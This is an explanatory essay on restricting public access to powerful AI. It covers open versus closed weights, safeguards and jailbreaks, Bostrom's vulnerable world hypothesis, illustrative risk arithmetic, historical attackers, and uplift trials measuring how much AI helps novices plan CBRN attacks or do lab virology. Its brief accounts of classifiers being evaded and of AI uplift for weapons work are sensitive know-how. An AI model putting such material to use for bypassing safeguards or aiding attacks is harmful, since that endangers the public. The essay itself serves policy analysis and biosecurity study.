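# Should individuals have access to powerful AI? The case for restriction and the comparison with weapons

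## What does it mean to restrict access to powerful AI?

Powerful AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work. Some writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). Debates about access concern who may use such systems, for which purposes, and who decides. These questions are difficult because the same general skills can serve many purposes. A system that can help a biologist design a medicine can probably also help someone else design a pathogen. Companies already sell access to very capable systems to anyone with an account, and some developers release theirs as free downloadable files.

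Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses a more demanding definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. It could work unsupervised on a task for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. It is debatable whether any model available in December 2026 meets this definition, though some already do work that would occupy experts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists, among the results of pre-release testing, two solved problems in black hole physics and a formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours. The dispute over access does not depend on whether a model meets the definition, because a model that fell short of experts at writing novels could still exceed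 them at breaking into computers.

### Closed models, open weights and safeguards

A model of this kind is a large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, so access depends first on who has the file.

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, and users send requests over the internet to a service run by the developer or a partner. The developer can monitor and limit use, ban users or withdraw the model. Anthropic, for example, at one point suspended access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and later restored it. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter its weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the tradeoff. People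 who run an open-weight model on their own machines send no data to the provider, can adapt the model to their tasks, and don't have to worry that the provider will change or retire it. But the developer permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, control who has access or take the model back.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The difference hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run the model.

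Safeguards are measures to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. The simplest is refusal training, in which developers train the model to decline certain requests. People keep finding ways around it, known as jailbreaks, so some companies add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, used such classifiers at launch. When one flagged a request as concerning cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answered instead, and the user was told of the switch. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious, which meant they also caught some harmless requests, but more than 95 per cent of sessions never triggered them. The company also keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests.

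Anthropic gave two reasons for drawing the lines so wide. The first is uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of success at a harmful task compared with what that person could do without it. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives no uplift. The second is that much advanced work is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. A hospital's security team and an extortionist would ask the same questions about a flaw in the hospital's software, and a classifier that receives only the question can't tell them apart.

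Trusted access is the usual answer to that problem. A provider verifies certain users and gives them capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same underlying model. Any customer can use Fable, which has the safeguards on, and organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has some of them off. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong hacking skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

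### Who can use what in December 2026

The public already has access to powerful AI. The Chinese news site DoNews reported in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying. Google reported in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) that its assistant, Gemini, passed a billion monthly users in August. Many of these people use free or cheaper versions, but the best public models are not expensive. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million it writes.

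The makers of these models rate them as dangerous without safeguards. OpenAI uses its own Preparedness Framework, which ties safety measures to levels of capability. It rates both models it launched in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September about an earlier version, explains that "Critical" means the model, given the right tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The safeguards around the model are what keep an ordinary subscriber from using that ability.

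A much smaller group has greater access, including verified users of trusted-access schemes and the developers' own staff, who work with stronger models before anyone outside can. Anthropic gave the first model of the Mythos class to a limited group of security and infrastructure organisations in April 2026, two months before the general public got anything comparable. OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before its release because the model had triggered the company's safety protocols, as Fadilpašić reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026). Outsiders cannot reliably tell how far ahead the unreleased models are at any given time.

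Open-weight models trail closed ones by some months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag looks longer for hacking skill. AISI put it at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The general and hacking comparisons both leave out models that closed developers had not yet released.

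### What a rule can restrict

Rules that restrict access can apply to the item, the person, the use or the maker, and people who argue about them often have different kinds in mind. Alcohol law includes all four. Many American states ban powdered alcohol for all buyers, which restricts the item. Shops may not sell beer to children, which restricts the person. Adults may buy beer but may not drive after drinking it, which restricts the use. In Britain and the United States, nobody may distil spirits without official approval, which restricts the maker.

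Each kind of restriction has a counterpart in AI. A law against possessing a model above a certain capability would restrict the item. Anthropic's verification programmes restrict the person. Fable's classifiers restrict the use, because they block the same requests from everyone. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act restrict the maker. As Amodei describes them, they essentially require the companies that build the most advanced models to be open about how they manage risk, and they exempt smaller firms. Real schemes mix these kinds. Fable and Mythos together restrict use but let certain people get an exemption.

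Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that the usual debate over open and closed release conflates how capable a system may become with who may obtain a given capability. They propose that regulators divide access into three tiers. Small models for learning would be open to everyone, weights included, and could be used anonymously. More capable models for research and business would require registration and proof of identity, with controls that tighten as capability rises. The most capable models would go only to vetted organisations for recorded purposes, and nobody would publish these models' weights. On a plain reading, this would take the best models of 2026 away from ordinary subscribers, which is much stricter than the large companies' current practice. Toh and Jain also propose a level of capability, above the top tier, that nobody should build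 or deploy under any conditions.

Access can be restricted by licensing or by prohibition. Licensing, as with driving, gives permission to hold or use something to people who meet set conditions, and the permission can be withdrawn. Prohibition bans private possession altogether, even for someone who could pass a test or background check. A licensing system needs someone to judge applicants and a way to revoke permission. A prohibition removes the need to judge applicants, but it excludes honest researchers along with people who would do harm. It also need not bind the state. Governments keep weapons that they forbid to all citizens, and they could likewise go on using AI systems that they ban from private hands.

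So far the companies have imposed most of the restrictions themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It adds that most such risk management was still voluntary. When Amodei wrote, nothing obliged a company to keep its classifiers, and dropping them would save money. On some Anthropic models, they came to nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running the model.

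### The argument for restriction

Amodei traces the worry behind all these schemes to *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay the computer scientist Bill Joy published in 2000. Mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and in the past few people had both. Someone with the training to release a plague has usually spent years acquiring it, and has a career, a stable temperament and a lot to lose. The people who do want to kill strangers in large numbers mostly lack the skill. Amodei fears that a model able to coach an average person through the work, step by step over weeks or months, would give them that skill.

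That is a reason for alarm, but it takes further premises to justify restriction. The full argument has five premises.

1. *In any large population some people would cause mass harm if they could.* Someone who rejects this believes that the wish is so rare, or so seldom survives months of patient preparation, that practically nobody would act on it.
2. *Powerful AI would make them able.* The sceptic here believes that the real obstacles are materials, equipment and practised hands, and that advice from a computer removes none of them.
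3. *Defences would not stop enough of them.* To deny this is to believe that vaccines, screening of suspicious orders, repaired software and ordinary police work, all of them improved by AI, would defeat nearly every attempt.
4. *Restriction would keep the capability from most of them.* Those who disagree believe that anyone determined enough would get it anyway, from a downloaded model, a stolen copy or a supplier abroad.
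5. *Restriction would do less harm than it prevents, counting the power it leaves with those who keep access.* An opponent on this point believes that a world in which a few companies and governments hold the capability is worse than one in which everybody does.

If all five premises hold, the general public should not have access to powerful AI. Someone could accept the danger in full and still oppose restriction because it would not work or would do too much harm. Amodei's essay provides most of the material for the first three premises, but also much of the case against the fifth, because he worries more about the use of AI to seize or hold power, probably by established actors, than about destruction by individuals. He also does not conclude that the public should be denied access. He proposes safeguards on the models, transparency laws followed by narrower rules as evidence builds, and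 better defences against disease, while Anthropic continues to sell access.

The premises can also hold for some capabilities but not others. Amodei considers biology a much greater risk than hacking, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have at least some hope of keeping up with them. A reader persuaded by this might want to restrict AI help with virology but leave help with most programming open.

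Supporters of restriction also compare powerful AI to the most destructive weapons, which societies already bar individuals from owning. No one may keep a nuclear warhead or nerve gas at home, however good their character, and hardly anyone who defends gun ownership wants that changed. Most people therefore already accept that a rule may bind everyone because of what a few would do, and anyone who wants to treat powerful AI differently has to explain how it differs. Amodei draws a more limited lesson from weapons. He thinks the treaties against biological weapons suggest that even hostile governments might agree on restraint in this one area, because dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks either. Those who reject the analogy believe that a tool nearly all its owners would use for ordinary work is not a weapon in the relevant sense, whatever a few of them might do with it.

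## How many dangerous people would it take?

The argument for restriction assumes that any large population includes some people who would cause mass harm if they could. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which begins with an imaginary history of the atomic bomb.

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make a bomb, a scenario he calls "easy nukes". Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government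 that believed him might have closed the physics departments, but the banned students would have guessed at the reason until some of them got it right. It would have been too late to confiscate the materials, because every building contained glass. In Bostrom's optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, the survivors give up glass and electricity, and the authorities execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. He concludes that humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

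### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, it is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than 7.5 per cent of humanity.

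The "semi-anarchic default condition" is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which he defines by three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
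- **Diverse motivations.** People and states have the usual wide range of human motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom classes easy nukes as a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The easier an attack is, the less destructive each one needs to be for the technology to qualify. Bostrom thinks that if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, this might not qualify, since most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend the year making a germ that could kill billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

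Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. On that view, it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Nielsen believed something like this for most of his life but now doubts it. He thinks many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious without having an argument for it, and he recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, assured people that the atomic bomb would never go off.

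### The arithmetic

Type-1 vulnerabilities depend on large numbers, and a short formula shows how. Suppose N people hold a dangerous capability. Each has a chance p of trying to use it for mass harm in a given year, and each attempt has a chance s of success. A given person then succeeds with probability ps and does not with probability 1 − ps. If everyone acts independently, the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − ps)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

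1 − (1 − ps)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Nps),

where the approximation holds because ps is tiny. The quantity Nps is the average number of successes a year.

The figures here are purely illustrative. If a billion people have the capability, one in 10 million of them tries each year, and 1 per cent of attempts succeed, there are a hundred attempts a year and, on average, one success. Nps is then 1, and the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent a year. Over ten years, at least one success is practically certain. If only 10,000 people have the capability and nothing else changes, the yearly risk falls to about 1 in 100,000.

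*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses a two-parameter model to estimate how long civilizations survive once many individuals can end them. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the same kind of arithmetic to people who already have relevant skills. About 180,000 people wrote five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilization-ending plague, the median time until one of them did so would be 3.8 years. Knowledge may not be enough without money, staff and equipment, so the paper also considers 2,755 better-resourced entities, which would give a median of 251 years. The one-in-a-million rate is a guess, and both medians depend on it.

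Halving the number of dangerous people would lower the yearly risk in the illustrative case only from 63 to 39 per cent. Bostrom expects it to reduce the total risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by even less, perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude how many attackers a future technology would require. Halving their number helps only if the requirement lies between the old number and the new one, and a factor of two covers a small part of that range. By the same reasoning, halving the number of people with access to powerful AI would not achieve much. The illustrative restriction works because it cuts that number by a factor of 100,000.

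That case also assumes that people without access have no chance of succeeding. If one in every 10,000 attempts by the excluded billion succeeded without AI, the risk under restriction would be about 1 per cent a year, far above 1 in 100,000. The benefit of restriction therefore depends on how much AI adds to what people can already do.

### Where the formula fails

Real attempts are not independent, partly because all attackers face the same obstacles. A success rate of 1 per cent can mean that each attempt has a separate 1 per cent chance of working, or that there is a 1 per cent chance that the method works for nearly all amateurs and a 99 per cent chance that it works for none. With a hundred attempts a year, the yearly risk of at least one success is 63 per cent on the first reading and about 1 per cent on the second. On the second reading, the risk hardly grows over ten years, because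 later attackers run into whatever stopped the earlier ones. But if the method does work, about a hundred attacks would succeed in the first year. Someone who picks a low value of s because they doubt that AI advice would work at all is using the second reading, so the formula will overestimate the risk for them.

Attackers also copy each other. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) fitted a contagion model to recent American killings with four or more dead. It found that each mass killing with firearms incites at least 0.30 new ones, and that the raised risk lasts 13 days on average. Lankford and Tomek disputed this in 2017 with a model in which killings do not influence one another. *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* then tested both models on 232 killings from 2006 to 2013 and found that the contagion model fitted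 better, because more killings happened in the few days after an earlier one than chance would predict.

If each copycat attempt inspired others at the same rate, a hundred attempts would become about 143, and the illustrative risk would rise from 63 to 76 per cent. This modest increase is less worrying than what would follow a first success. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack by an individual, everyone would be thinking about the idea. The formula gives only the chance of that first attack, not of the later ones it would encourage.

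The formula also treats the people who keep access as a random sample of the public. A small group of trained specialists would be much better at causing harm, and a bad selection process could favor people who are more likely to try. The table shows how much this could matter, again with invented figures.

| Who has the capability | Number of people (N) | Chance each tries in a year (p) | Chance an attempt succeeds (s) | Yearly risk of at least one success |
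|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 63% |
| A small group, as skilled as the public | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| A small group of specialists | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Specialists more inclined to attack | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 5% |

If a single specialist were certain to try, the risk would be at least 50 per cent, however few colleagues they had. Restriction still lowers the risk in every row, but by how much depends on who still has access and how well anyone can screen them.

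### Ability and motive

So far, everyone in a group has had the same p and the same s. The argument Amodei takes from Bill Joy is about how the two are correlated. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy observed that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and biological and chemical programmes had tended to require large-scale activities. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need none of these, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Amodei contrasts the settled expert with the unskilled would-be killer, and suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated.

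The average of ps across a population equals the average p times the average s, plus the covariance of the two. If the people most likely to attack are the least likely to succeed, the covariance is negative and the risk is lower than the product of the averages. Suppose a population of a billion includes a million experts, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of attempting an attack in a given year and a 10 per cent chance of succeeding if they try. Everyone else has a one-in-10-million chance of trying each year and always fails. The yearly risk of a successful attack is then 1 in 10,000. If AI gives everyone else a 1 per cent chance of success, the risk rises to 63 per cent, even though no one has become more likely to try.

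It is less clear whether the correlation exists. Amodei acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to contradict him. He answers that when an attack requires high ability, the people who succeed will have it, even if most people who would like to attack do not. He predicts that if AI removed the barrier, less able people would start to carry out such attacks, as they already do with school shootings. This reasoning is sound, but it also means that a list of successful attackers can't confirm the correlation. Confirming it would also require information about people who wanted to kill on a large scale but gave up or never began.

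The three cases Amodei discusses are therefore little evidence of how common such people are, but they show what stopped some capable attackers from doing more harm.

Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician who killed three people and wounded many others with bombs over 17 years. He was intelligent and very patient, and Joy remarks that we are lucky he was not a molecular biologist. An AI tutor could have supplied much of the knowledge he lacked. But he may not have wanted to start a plague. He was driven by an anti-technological ideology and attacked particular people, including the computer scientist David Gelernter, whom he injured. A contagious disease would have been a poor way to target them.

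Bruce Ivins was a biodefence researcher who seems to have sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. His case is the best evidence that an expert can also want to do harm. A rule restricting dangerous biology to vetted professionals would probably have left him with access. Amodei says that none of the three cases involved a contagious agent because such agents were beyond the attackers' abilities. That explanation is less convincing for Ivins, who worked on biological threats for a living, than for the other two. He may not have wanted to kill as many people as a contagious agent could.

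Aum Shinrikyo is the strongest evidence for the premise. This Japanese cult released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people by Amodei's count and injuring hundreds. It also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola. Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, worked on these attempts, but in Amodei's account he lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. Bostrom believes that Aum and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons, would probably have used them. Aum was an organised group with money, some training and the wish to kill on a large scale, but it failed on the technical work. Since a trained virologist had already failed, it is unclear whether better advice would have been enough.

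### How often do killers seek the deadliest means?

Attacks with biological agents are rare. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 risk assessment that listed 24 crimes from 1990 to 2015 and 42 terrorist incidents from 1972 to 2014, or about one of each a year. Many such events are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody, and only one of the 42 terrorist incidents, the anthrax letters, caused deaths. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives a lower figure of 33 terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019.

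Chemical attacks are more common. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* counted 353 incidents and 44 deaths. That toll is probably too low, because it includes only seven deaths from the Tokyo attack. A terrorism database that *Resilience of German clinics in amok and terrorist situations* used in 2019 held about 178,000 events of all kinds. Chemical and biological attacks together therefore make up roughly one in 500 terrorist events, though the ratio is imprecise because the counts may not come from the same database.

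Terrorists may avoid such weapons because they are hard to make, in which case AI could lead to many more attempts. Or most attackers may prefer guns and bombs, in which case AI would change much less. The illustrative calculation implicitly assumes the first explanation, because its hundred attempts a year are about fifty times the recorded yearly rate of biological incidents. With two attempts a year and the same 1 per cent success rate, the yearly risk would be about 2 per cent rather than 63 per cent. Over 35 years, that still adds up to an even chance of a successful attack, which few people would accept when an attack might kill millions.

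A little evidence supports the second explanation. Amodei describes the methods of mass murderers as a grotesque sort of fad. Serial killers were very common in America in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings replaced them in the 1990s and 2000s, although no new technology caused the change. Murderers seem to have copied each other. If so, most of them do not look for the deadliest method, and a more lethal one could be available for years before anyone used it. Copying could also make biological attacks popular after a single famous case.

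### Would anyone follow a plan for months?

Amodei says the "best objection" to his view, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is the gap between what AI makes possible and what violent people would choose to do. Biological attacks may not appeal to them, because the attacker is reasonably likely to catch the disease, the weapon doesn't suit military fantasies, and it is hard to target specific people. Even with AI guidance, the work might take months, and most disturbed people may lack the patience.

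Amodei replies that this would be flimsy protection. Disturbed people's motives can change for any reason, and some have already used language models in attacks, though not biological ones. Ideological terrorists can also be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. Future biology might allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would give some attackers a new reason to choose biological weapons. Amodei thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as the means became widely available, but he expects the chances to add up to a serious risk over millions of people and several years.

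Under the formula, if only one in a hundred of the people who would otherwise try had the patience to finish, the illustrative risk would fall from 63 per cent a year to about 1 per cent, or nearly 10 per cent over a decade. That is a large reduction, but the remaining risk is still too high to dismiss. Patience may also matter less as AI systems do more of the work. A person who would never study virology for six months might still tell an AI agent to plan the project and order the supplies. Some laboratory work would remain, so the objection about patience is stronger for biology than for hacking, where software can carry out the whole attack.

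### Has the individual become more dangerous?

In a 2018 post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that ever smaller groups can do ever more damage, a trend many of Bostrom's readers assume. People often cite guns, germs, planes and computer hacking as examples, but Hanson had yet to see anyone show a data series with this trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors and not found one. Sandberg reported that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar by one index, and that the heavier weapons need big support teams.

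This is a good reason to doubt that history is already moving towards easy nukes. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom, who agrees that nobody has drawn a black ball yet and whose hypothesis is about future technologies. Sandberg's remark about support teams suggests why AI might differ from earlier inventions. If individuals have lacked the deadliest weapons because these require a large skilled team, then a technology that can replace part of that team, which guns and aircraft didn't do, removes part of the protection.

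Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". People can imagine unlikely catastrophes that more government control would prevent and equally unlikely ones that it would cause, and it may be very hard to weigh one against the other. He complains that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger governance but not for new dangers.

### The charge of totalitarianism

The dangers are easy to see in Bostrom's remedies. He lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world:

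1. Restrict technological development.
2. Ensure that there is no large population of actors with the usual wide range of human motives.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

He considers a general halt to technological development unrealistic and ruinously expensive, though he favours slowing the most dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would not help enough, for the reason given above. The remaining options are policing and global governance. Some Type-1 vulnerabilities would need both, because a single country that failed to police its citizens could let an attacker destroy everyone else.

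Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He also argues that a government could not wait to build it until somebody published a dangerous discovery, because there might then be only hours or days to act.

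Critics have accused Bostrom of inviting totalitarian rule, though he raises much of this objection himself. The system he describes could protect despots from rebellion and push people into bland conformity, and if the wrong people took control of a world government, they might never give it up. Even a system kept on standby would be what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that careful design might reduce the danger, for example by requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone could use the system. A project begun in calm times might also prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He claims only that vulnerability is one reason in favour of such powers, and does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them.

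Milan Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* defends Bostrom on this point, because the measures Bostrom describes are meant to grow with the size of the threat. But Ćirković also argues that totalitarianism turns some of its victims against humanity, so increasing surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual and then seem to justify still more surveillance. His main example, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, makes the mechanism plausible but can't show how often it happens. Nielsen hopes for a solution in what he calls provably beneficial surveillance, with strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and leave ordinary liberties intact, though he doesn't yet know how to build it.

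Access to AI can be restricted without anything like the Panopticon. In one of his narrower proposals, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. A closed AI model works similarly, since its provider sees what people ask the model but doesn't need to see what they do at home. Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may be temporary. They also depend on the provider keeping control of the machine or model. Once people can run a capable model on their own computers, enforcing a ban would mean finding out what is on those computers, which is much closer to searching every house for glass.

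## How much does AI add to what a malicious person can do?

The second premise of the argument for restriction is that powerful AI would enable mass harm by people who otherwise could not cause it. Researchers test this with uplift trials, in which they give AI to one group and only ordinary sources to a similar group, then compare the results.

Researchers can report uplift as a ratio or as a difference, and the two can give very different impressions. A fivefold increase could raise one attacker's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, and another's from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. The expected number of additional successful attacks depends on the difference and the number of attempts, so a large ratio may matter little if the starting chance was tiny and few people try.

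### Marginal risk

The usual framework for these comparisons comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds to what already exists. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of an assessment:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
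3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier work on dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and concluded that it was not good enough to characterise the marginal risk of open models. Most of the controlled trials were run later.

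The answer depends heavily on what the AI is compared with, which can be a textbook, a search engine or an older model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared the company's open-weight model with an existing one, Kimi K3, and found no material uplift from either in a small test. Comparison with an existing model is a sensible way to decide on a single release, but it can miss risk that builds up over several. If five successive models each raised an attacker's chance of success by 20 per cent over the model before, no release would look alarming, yet attackers would end up about 2.5 times as likely to succeed as they were at the start.

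### Answers and plans

AI systems began to beat biologists on written tests in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The top score on the test was only 43.8 per cent, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, gives the virologists' average as 22.1 per cent. These scores measure the model working alone, and a novice using it might not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

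Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave such questions to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did a single programming task, either with AI or without it. Everyone could use the internet, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

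Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy was low in both groups, though, at roughly 17 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without. Experts had taken four of the tests using the internet but not AI, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favour the novices. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not getting everything they could from the AI.

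An attacker needs a complete plan, not just correct answers to separate questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. One group used a pre-release model from the start. A second had only the internet, and a third wrote a plan with the internet and then revised it with the model. Specialists scored each stage without knowing which plans involved AI.

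The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model raised some score by a statistically significant amount that was also at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biology showed the least uplift, even though specialists rated 19 per cent of the model-assisted biological work as expert level. Requiring improvement in both new and revised plans guards against false alarms, but it may be too strict, because an attacker who gets a much better first plan has gained something even if the model doesn't help with revisions. Amazon added safeguards before release, and the model then stayed below the thresholds in a repeat test.

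A written plan can show whether someone can find information, put the steps in order and avoid mistakes that a specialist would catch on paper, but not whether they would notice an experiment going wrong or be able to fix it. Nobody carried out the plans in the Amazon study, so the scores for likelihood of success are expert guesses.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of practical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety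 classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody received a protocol, and the only training was in laboratory safety and the general use of AI.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed them. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

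The trial's finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other results suggest a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect,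 such as a fivefold increase, looks unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

Part of the problem was bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks. One task began with choosing the right materials from a list, which requires only a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people with a correct choice because their orders included the right items, but many of them then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 people succeeded. The success rate for the practical part could therefore be as high as 41 per cent.

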